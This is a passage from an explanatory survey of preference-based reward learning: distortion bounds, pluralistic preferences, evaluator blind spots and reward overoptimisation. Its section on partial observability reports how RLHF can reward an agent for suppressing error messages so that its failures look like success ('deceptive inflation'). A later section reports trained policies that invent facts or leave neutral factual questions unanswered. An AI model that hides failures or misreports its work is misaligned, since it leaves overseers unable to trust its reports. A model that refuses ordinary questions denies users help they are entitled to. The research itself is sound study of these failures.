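| $s$ | Chance of choosing the better response when the gap is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning (best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
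|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. When $s=10$, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 73%. A gap ten times larger raises it only to about 100%, so mild preferences have too much influence. This can produce a distortion of nearly 5. Suppose World 1 had 98 more copies of B, so that A competes with 99 identical responses. Every pair has a 50% win rate, so the data don't distinguish A from the others. A random choice has an average utility of about 0.071, whereas always producing A would give 0.316, about 4.5 times as much. Making the majority's preference milder and adding more responses brings the ratio closer to 5.

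Nash learning achieves the bound because its policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. Converting that win rate into utility loses the factor once, while the upper bound for RLHF loses it twice because the Borda count compares both policies with a third group of responses. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and that DPO has the same distortion in their setting.

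RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the policy close to a reference model that rarely produces the best response. Suppose $s=10$ and there are three responses:

- One person in 2,500 values B at 1 and the others at 0.
- Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0.

C beats both A and B almost every time, but B wins 0.045% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 0.032%. If C appears in the data 10,000 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C outweigh the direct comparisons between A and B, which A wins 73% of the time, and the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model almost never produces C, and the KL limit lets the policy move freely only between A and B, the policy trained with RLHF will produce B nearly all the time. B's average utility is 0.0004, and A's is about 250 times higher.

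In examples of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with $s$. If the data can also include particular pairs far more often than others, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $s$. Both results use artificial data, and the three-response example needs comparison data very different from the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons come from the reference model, as they often do in practice. Nash learning has the stronger guarantee, but that guarantee isn't evidence that RLHF usually performs hundreds of times worse.

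Serving everyone the same policy also loses utility. If half of users value one response at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite preferences, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a system given each user's type can achieve 1.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups of users, such as age groups or people with similar account settings. Groups can overlap, which rules out training a separate policy for each. Their algorithm, GLHF, learns one policy that takes a user's groups into account. With enough data, its distortion within every group is no higher than the best possible bound for the whole population. One comparison per person is enough. The number of people needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest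 group.

If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it every time, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the test didn't check whether people choose as the model assumes. The developer also has to specify the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If group membership contains no information about preferences, the original bound can't be improved.

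### What can be recovered by tracking who answered?

Asking the same person more than once can distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose two responses each win half the comparisons between them. If everyone is indifferent, a person asked twice about the pair will give the same answer half the time. If people belong to two camps with strong views, they will almost always give the same answer both times.

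Shirali and colleagues use this idea to improve DPO. If $J_1$ is the chance that a random person chooses a response twice, and $J_2$ is the chance that they choose it once and then reject it, the variance of people's choice probabilities is

$$J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$$

This measure is 0 if everyone is indifferent and 0.25 if two equal-sized groups always make opposite choices. The method uses it to estimate how much reward gaps vary from person to person, then corrects the DPO objective. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

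The correction is only approximate, and two answers per person aren't always enough. In both worlds with a mild majority and an intense minority, 37% of people would choose A twice and 37% would choose B twice. Three independent answers per person would distinguish the two worlds. In World 1, 33% would choose A every time and 27% would choose B every time, and these figures would be reversed in World 2. Real people may remember their first answer, which would make the repeats less informative.

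A developer who knows the annotators' types can recover the average reward exactly. Shirali and colleagues collect an answer from every type for each pair, then train only on pairs where all the types agree. This works because if each type follows Bradley–Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are

$$\prod_u e^{r_u(y_1)-r_u(y_2)}=e^{\sum_u [r_u(y_1)-r_u(y_2)]}$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of type $u$. The unanimous votes therefore reveal the sum of the gaps. In the summary example, the short summary wins only 49.7% of all comparisons with the medium one. It wins 73% of the unanimous votes, which correctly shows that its average reward is higher.

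However, the three types agree only 9% of the time in that example, so the method discards 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training objective that adjusts the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best policy must discard data this way. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the data, but it takes more computation and memory.

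They also tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with three simulated types who cared only about length. The method raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. It needed many more answers than ordinary training, because the simulation kept asking all three types about each pair until they agreed.

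Both methods assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given gap in reward. If one type of annotator answers more carefully than another, its preferences will look stronger and count for more in the average. Comparisons alone can't show whether a consistent annotator cares more or just pays closer attention.

A developer can look for signs of disagreement even when nobody recorded who gave each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some people had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of the new method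 did so for 32% of the prompts when it scored responses by their average utility, but for only 13% when it used a value near the bottom of their range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% with either score.

That is useful as a warning, but it isn't a general way to recover people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't reliably learn how much reward gaps vary between people when the data is anonymous. The estimated ranges therefore depend on the extra assumption that utilities for different responses vary independently.

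A developer who knows what each person wants must still decide how to combine their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. It shows how a developer can maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. It also shows that following the preferences of one randomly chosen person gives nobody a reason to lie, although it may produce lower average welfare.

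### Finer features expose more conflicts

A reward model converts a response into a list of features, called a representation, and scores those features, so two responses with the same features must receive the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a richer representation can expose conflicts that no single reward can resolve.

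They split the reward model's excess loss (its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of win rates) into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. Agreement cost comes from win rates that no set of rewards can reproduce, even when the model tells the responses apart.

The three-way cycle shows how agreement cost can replace embedding loss. If the features don't distinguish A, B and C at all, the reward model has to predict 50% for every pair, and the excess loss is all embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the best-fitting rewards are still equal, so the predictions are still 50%. The excess loss is the same size, but it is now all agreement cost.

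Dong and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes and sushi. As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

A reward model can always ignore a new feature, so with perfect fitting and no other restrictions, adding one can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The increases in that last finding probably came from imperfect fitting or from limits on the rewards. But once most of the remaining loss is agreement cost, a larger reward model won't remove it. The developer would need to model different people separately or use a method that doesn't require a single reward.

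## What can be learned when evaluators cannot see or weigh everything?

Even one person with consistent values can give misleading comparisons if they can't see what a system did. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands and report only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem by changing one assumption of the standard model. Evaluators still want the highest return, but they see only observations, such as a log file, and have to guess what happened.

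Suppose an evaluator who sees observations $o$ assigns a probability $B(\tau\mid o)$ to each trajectory $\tau$ that could have produced them. The evaluator then values the observations at the expected return

$$\hat G(o)=\sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

and chooses between two sets of observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these estimates in place of the true returns. A developer who assumes that evaluators see everything will mistake the estimates for the returns. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore selects the policy whose observations look best to evaluators, as long as the same events always produce the same observations. DPO has the same problem.

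### When hiding an error looks better than avoiding it

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Evaluators dislike this, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one.

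If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The true returns are 1 and −5. Suppose evaluators consider the two explanations equally likely, so they value the log at −2 either way. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the three main policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True expected return | Expected return according to evaluators |
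|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −0.7 |

Of the three policies, stopping is best and hiding errors is worst, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Evaluators cannot tell that policy's failures from stopping, and they occasionally see it succeed.

Greater suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. If evaluators think there is a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they value stopping at −4.4, hiding errors at about −2.9 and trying openly at −2.5. RLHF then selects trying openly, which is actually 3.5 points worse than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Above one third, trying openly is the best policy, and enough suspicion leads RLHF to select it.

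Evaluators who can't see everything can't always fix the problem by answering differently. Suppose a robot can wash the dishes or put them away dirty, and evaluators see only a closed cupboard and any broken plates. Washing occasionally breaks a plate. If evaluators prefer the closed cupboard with no broken plates, training favours putting the dishes away dirty, because that never breaks anything. If they prefer broken plates, training favours breaking them on purpose. No ranking of these two observations makes washing the dishes the single best policy.

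### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways that a policy can exploit evaluators' limited view. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which evaluators overrate its return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which they underrate it. Either error is zero when it doesn't apply. Let $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$ be the averages of these errors under policy $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ its true expected return, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return according to evaluators. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows:

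- **Deceptive inflation** if both $E^+$ and $\hat J$ are higher. It looks better, and evaluators overrate it more.
- **Overjustification** if both $E^-$ and $J$ are lower. Evaluators underrate it less, but it performs worse.

Deceptive inflation occurs when evaluators' false beliefs grow while the policy's apparent performance improves, whether or not there is any intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The proof starts from the fact that $\hat J-J=E^+-E^-$ for every policy. Let $\pi$ be the selected policy and $\pi^*$ the truly optimal one. Then

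$$[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi^*)]+[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)]=[E^+(\pi)-E^+(\pi^*)]+[E^-(\pi^*)-E^-(\pi)]$$

The left side is positive because $\pi$ looks better but is actually worse, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the first bracket is positive and overjustification if the second is.

With 50/50 beliefs in the CUDA example, the equation is $1.3+4.4=2.7+3$. Hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2.7, which is deceptive inflation. It also lowers the underestimation error from 3 to 0, so it technically also counts as overjustification, even though it doesn't help evaluators understand anything. Trying openly when evaluators are 90% suspicious is a clearer case, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of true return to avoid looking as if it has hidden a failure.

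These errors would disappear on average if evaluators knew exactly which policy had produced each log and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, evaluators who knew that an agent always tried CUDA and hid its failures would correctly value a silent log at −5. Expecting this of evaluators is unrealistic, particularly because training keeps changing the policy.

### What a developer can recover from known beliefs

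A developer who knows the evaluators' beliefs can do better by treating their choices as evidence about expected returns. Lang and colleagues show exactly what remains undetermined after unlimited comparisons. A return function $\tilde G$ fits the data if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

Here $c$ is a constant. The condition $G'\in\ker B$ means that $G'$ averages to zero under the evaluators' beliefs, whatever they observe. The condition $G'\in\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ means that $G'$ comes from adding up rewards for individual states along a trajectory. Lang and colleagues call the set of functions that meet both conditions the ambiguity. This ambiguity can change which policy is best, unlike potential shaping, which normally changes all returns by the same constant.

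Another example has no such ambiguity. An agent earns 1 point for installing Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library, for another 5. A failed attempt loses 1 point. NumPy installs successfully half the time, and by default the log records the attempt only if it fails. If the log mentions only Python, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that NumPy installed silently and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. Ordinary RLHF would select a verbose setting that proves NumPy was installed. This setting loses 1 point when the installation succeeds, because evaluators dislike long logs.

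A developer who knows these beliefs can calculate the true returns. Evaluators prefer a log with Python and a failed NumPy installation to one with only the failure, and the gap is 1, so installing Python is worth 1. Taking an empty log as zero, they value the ambiguous log at 1.5. If $x$ is the return when NumPy installs silently, then

$$0.9\times1+0.1x=1.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=6$$

This is the correct return and the only value that fits. Training then selects the default setting, which has an expected return of 3 instead of 2.5.

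When the ambiguity vanishes, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the margin for error may be small. If the developer assumed that evaluators put the chance of a silent installation at 12%, the calculation would give 5.2, and training would still select the default setting. At 20%, it would give 3.5, and training would go back to the verbose setting.

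Other cases leave an ambiguity that permits unlimited regret. Suppose options A and C look identical to evaluators, who think each is equally likely and so value what they see at 0. They can recognise option B, which they value at 1. A and C could be worth −100 and 100, or 100 and −100, and the evaluators would make the same choices. If the developer picks the wrong pair of rewards, the policy will choose A and lose 200 compared with C. The two rewards could be any distance apart as long as they average 0, so the possible loss has no upper limit.

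The CUDA example has this problem too, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed therefore fits the data.

Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of the CUDA and NumPy examples in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. Modelling the evaluators' beliefs led to the right policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. Real evaluators' beliefs would be much harder to model, since they differ from person to person and people don't imagine every possible trajectory. The researchers suggest modelling only what evaluators believe about the features that affect the reward, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. The second works only if developers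 can get accurate answers from the system.

### When the learner has to guess too

Sometimes the learner is the one that lacks information. For example, a chatbot sees a user's messages but not the user's goals. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that builds a model of how a hidden state changes and produces observations. The learner uses the model to estimate that state at each step, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to comparisons of whole trajectories. If the model is wrong, the learner assigns the wrong features to those trajectories.

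For small errors in the estimated states, their bound on the reward error has the form

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac dN}+C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $N$ the number of comparisons and $\varepsilon$ the error in the estimated states. The constants depend on the problem, and the formula omits logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the first term but does nothing to reduce the second. To reduce the second, the developer needs a better model of the hidden state, which could come from more recorded interactions. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the actual error stops falling.

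Errors in the estimated state can also build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci prevent this by assuming that

$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

The number $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap between different current states. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if two current states can never lead to the same next state. $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the overlap in observations in the same way. If $\kappa_P=0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, then $\alpha=0.5$, and the expected error never exceeds twice the bound on the error added in one step. If both are 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments, where old errors may take a long time to fade.

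### Differences that evaluators overlook

Evaluators may also have all the relevant information and fail to notice what matters. A false statement may make a long, fluent answer much worse than its rival, but if few evaluators check the statement, the votes could still split evenly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry model fits a small reward gap in both cases.

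Xing models the log-odds of choosing response $i$ over response $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij}=h_{ij}+a_{ij}(R_i-R_j)$$

where $R_i-R_j$ is the reward gap that the evaluator would find after careful thought. The attention multiplier $a_{ij}$, which can't be negative, sets how strongly that gap affects the choice. The default $h_{ij}$ covers habits such as favouring the first response or the more confident one. A similar formula follows from a theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information, and attention is then the reciprocal of that cost.

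Choice probabilities alone can't separate these three influences. Pick any rewards $v_i$ and any non-negative attention multipliers, however wrong, and set the defaults to

$$h_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-a_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$$

Substituting this into the model gives exactly the observed log-odds for every pair. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. A could be better by 1, with an attention multiplier of 1 and no default. Or B could be better by 3, with an attention multiplier of 0.5 and a default of 2.5 in A's favour, since $2.5-0.5\times3=1$. Collecting more votes would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

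Ruling out defaults does not remove the limitation that Kallus found when noise varies from pair to pair. Any rewards that rank every pair the way the majority does fit the data if attention for each pair is set to $\ell_{ij}/(v_i-v_j)$.

Uneven attention can make a Bradley–Terry model rank options in the wrong order even when most evaluators choose the better option in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A beats both B and C with about 60% of the vote, but B beats C with 88%, because that difference is easier to see. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted reward model ranks B above A. A consistent bias towards a confident tone can be harder to detect. If attention is the same for every pair, Bradley–Terry can fit the evaluators' choices perfectly by adding a bonus for confidence to the reward.

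Low attention also makes each answer less informative. If the attention multiplier $a$ is known and there is no default, the number of answers needed to reliably identify the better response is proportional to $1/(a^2\Delta^2)$ when $a\Delta$ is small, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. Reducing attention to a tenth therefore multiplies that number by about 100. If attention is zero, no number of answers is enough.

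Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes contained more cyclic preferences than chance would explain if each model had a single score. But the misfit was small, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. Uneven attention could explain the misfit, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts.

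Like Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Xing proposes using response times, along with other signs of evaluators' effort. Xing also suggests testing whether changes to the evaluation process increase attention to important differences. Support for response times comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some people were six times as sensitive to the difference as others. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while a response time carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They were also more likely to choose the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have looked at it longer because they were already leaning towards it.

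This is good evidence that response times contain information that choices lack, but it doesn't show that response times would expose a hidden flaw. Everyone could see the angles, while an evaluator who misses a false statement may respond just as they would to two equally good answers. To test this, developers would need answer pairs with known flaws, so they could compare the response times of evaluators who found the flaws with those of evaluators who didn't.

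### How systematic errors limit what more data can do

Developers often add evaluators to average out mistakes. That works for independent random errors, but not for mistakes that evaluators share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much these shared mistakes limit learning. In each of $K$ rounds, $M$ sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. The sources could be people or automated evaluators. An ideal evaluator would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability $p_k^*$ in round $k$, but source $m$ does so with probability $p_k^m$. The total deviation of each source is at most $\omega$:

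$$\sum_{k=1}^K |p_k^m-p_k^*|\le\omega$$

Random variation in the answers doesn't count towards $\omega$, because the sum compares probabilities. Regret here is the learner's total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in the probability that an ideal evaluator would prefer its trajectory to the reference.

Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\;\omega\right\}$$

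ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from random variation, so it falls as the number of sources rises. The second doesn't depend on the number of sources.

A simple example shows why $\omega$ is unavoidable. Suppose an ideal evaluator would prefer policy A to the reference 60% of the time and policy B to the reference 50% of the time. If every source instead prefers each policy to the reference 50% of the time, the learner can't tell which policy is better, however many sources it asks. A source deviates by 0.1 when the learner uses A and by 0 when it uses B, so a total deviation of 100 is enough to hide the difference for at least 1,000 rounds. Over those 1,000 rounds, a learner that guesses will use B about half the time and lose 0.1 each time it does, for a total regret of about 50.

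Shi and colleagues also present an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, its regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{K/M}+d\omega$. Suppose the sources deviate by one percentage point on average over 10,000 rounds, so $\omega=100$. With one source, $\sqrt{K/M}$ is also 100. With 100 sources it falls to 10, but $\omega$ is still 100. Once the two terms are equal, adding more sources helps little in the worst case. If the learner must also discover how its actions affect the environment, the bound has another term that extra sources don't reduce, since they judge the same trajectories.

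Regret also depends on how the algorithm combines answers. Shi and colleagues show that a standard method that treats all answers as unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, capped at order $K$. With $\omega=10$, one source and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000, compared with a lower bound of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The standard method can assign high certainty to a biased estimate and keep acting on it. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where its estimate is most uncertain, which limits how much a few biased answers can distort the estimate.

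For average regret to approach zero in the worst case, the total deviation $\omega$ must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Evaluators who make the same mistake at a constant rate don't meet this condition. In the CUDA example with 50/50 beliefs, the true value of a hidden failure is −5 and that of a visible one is −4, so an ideal evaluator would prefer the hidden failure 27% of the time. Evaluators who see only the logs value them at −2 and −4, so they prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time. Each such comparison adds 0.61 to $\omega$, so 1,000 of them add about 610.

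The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance, and its guarantee may fail if the true value is higher. Xing's construction suggests that a developer can't estimate $\omega$ from ordinary comparisons alone, since a systematic default can fit them perfectly. Checking some answers against more careful judgements would provide independent evidence. Lang and colleagues point to a related approach that combines a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheaper ones based on partial information.

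## Does a well-learned reward make the trained policy converge?

A reward model can be almost right on average and still lead to a bad policy, because training changes how often each kind of response appears. Suppose a reference model gives three kinds of answer to a factual question:

| Kind of answer | Share of the reference model's output | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
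| Mediocre | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Confident but invented | 1% | −1 | 3 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99% of outputs. When two randomly drawn answers are of different kinds, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.73. But the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward. Because $r$ is higher for the rare invented answers than for the good ones, the probability of invented answers grows faster.

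| Penalty $\beta$ | Good answers | Invented answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 60% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 49% | 1.93 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | 2.97 | −0.97 |

With correct rewards, the policy at $\beta=0.25$ would give good answers 98% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the worst answer initially makes up 2% of the output.

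Underrating answers does much less harm than overrating them. If the reward model had scored a rare kind of good answer at −3, the policy would avoid that kind and give other good answers instead. Average error counts both mistakes equally, but optimisation makes the policy give overrated answers more often and underrated ones less often.

As the penalty loosens, the true reward rises only while it covaries positively with the learned reward among the current policy's outputs. In the example, this covariance is 0.21 for the reference model and −0.94 at $\beta=0.5$. A developer who checked the reward model only on the reference model's answers would miss the negative covariance.

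### From average error to regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far a small average error can grow. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and let $C^\pi$ be the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses from a policy $\pi$. This is another measure of coverage, and a larger value means poorer coverage. The average size of the error under $\pi$ is then at most

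$$\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, $\varepsilon^2=0.01\times4^2=0.16$. A policy that always invents its answer has $C^\pi=100$, so the limit is $\sqrt{100\times0.16}=4$, which is how much the reward model overrates invented answers.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ when the developer knows only the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses. $C$ now describes the good policy the developer hopes to match. A reward model with a given error is therefore less useful when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses.

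They apply this to best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. More samples make it more likely that a good response is among them, but also that an overrated one is. In the worst case, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. In the example above, the average true reward is 0.87 with 5 samples and −0.27 with 100. When they used a real reward model to choose answers to school maths problems, accuracy also improved at first, then fell as $N$ grew.

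In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly mild kind of error, since they don't consistently favour any particular flaw.

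### How far does a KL penalty help?

A KL penalty limits the damage in the opening example, but even the best setting, near $\beta=1.35$, gives an average true reward of only 0.58. This is because a penalty strong enough to keep invented answers rare also leaves the policy producing many mediocre ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can offer almost no protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for large $t$. Scores above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average learned reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015, compared with 0.19 for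 choosing the better of two samples. The policy still behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so it is no more useful despite its much higher average score.

The result is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty loosens, provided that true quality has no upper limit. The opening example shows why independence matters. Its error never exceeds 4, so it has no heavy tail, but the policy still fails because the overrated answers are also the worst ones.

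Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that those two models didn't have the extreme problem, but the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of quality.

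A different penalty can use the same comparisons better. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio and so makes it expensive to turn a rare response into a common one. The best policy under a pure χ² penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

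where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now grows in proportion to the score above a threshold, instead of exponentially. With its best setting, this penalty achieves an average true reward of 0.89 in the opening example, compared with 0.58 for KL. A developer would still have to find that setting without seeing the true reward.

Their practical method, χPO, combines the χ² and KL penalties and changes only one line of DPO. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match. Standard methods may need good coverage of every policy that training could reach. Overoptimisation therefore comes partly from the algorithm, not only from a shortage of data. The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and they prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee for general preferences that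 no reward function describes.

### Learned reward rises while true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true, or "gold", reward. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, then optimised policies against those. As optimisation continued, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward peaked and then fell.

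If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the improvement peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-N formula was chosen using results for N up to 1,000, and it also predicted results for N up to 60,000.

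Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Like early stopping, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

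The true reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a standard KL penalty and used two larger reward models as the gold standard for the true reward. The gold reward levelled off and dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, but 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

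This experiment also shows that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it. The two learned reward models had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%. Policies trained against one of them invented details about nonexistent studies, towns or companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against the other left 67% to 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before training, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

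### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of adding comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset and split each set of responses into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with each model, using up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

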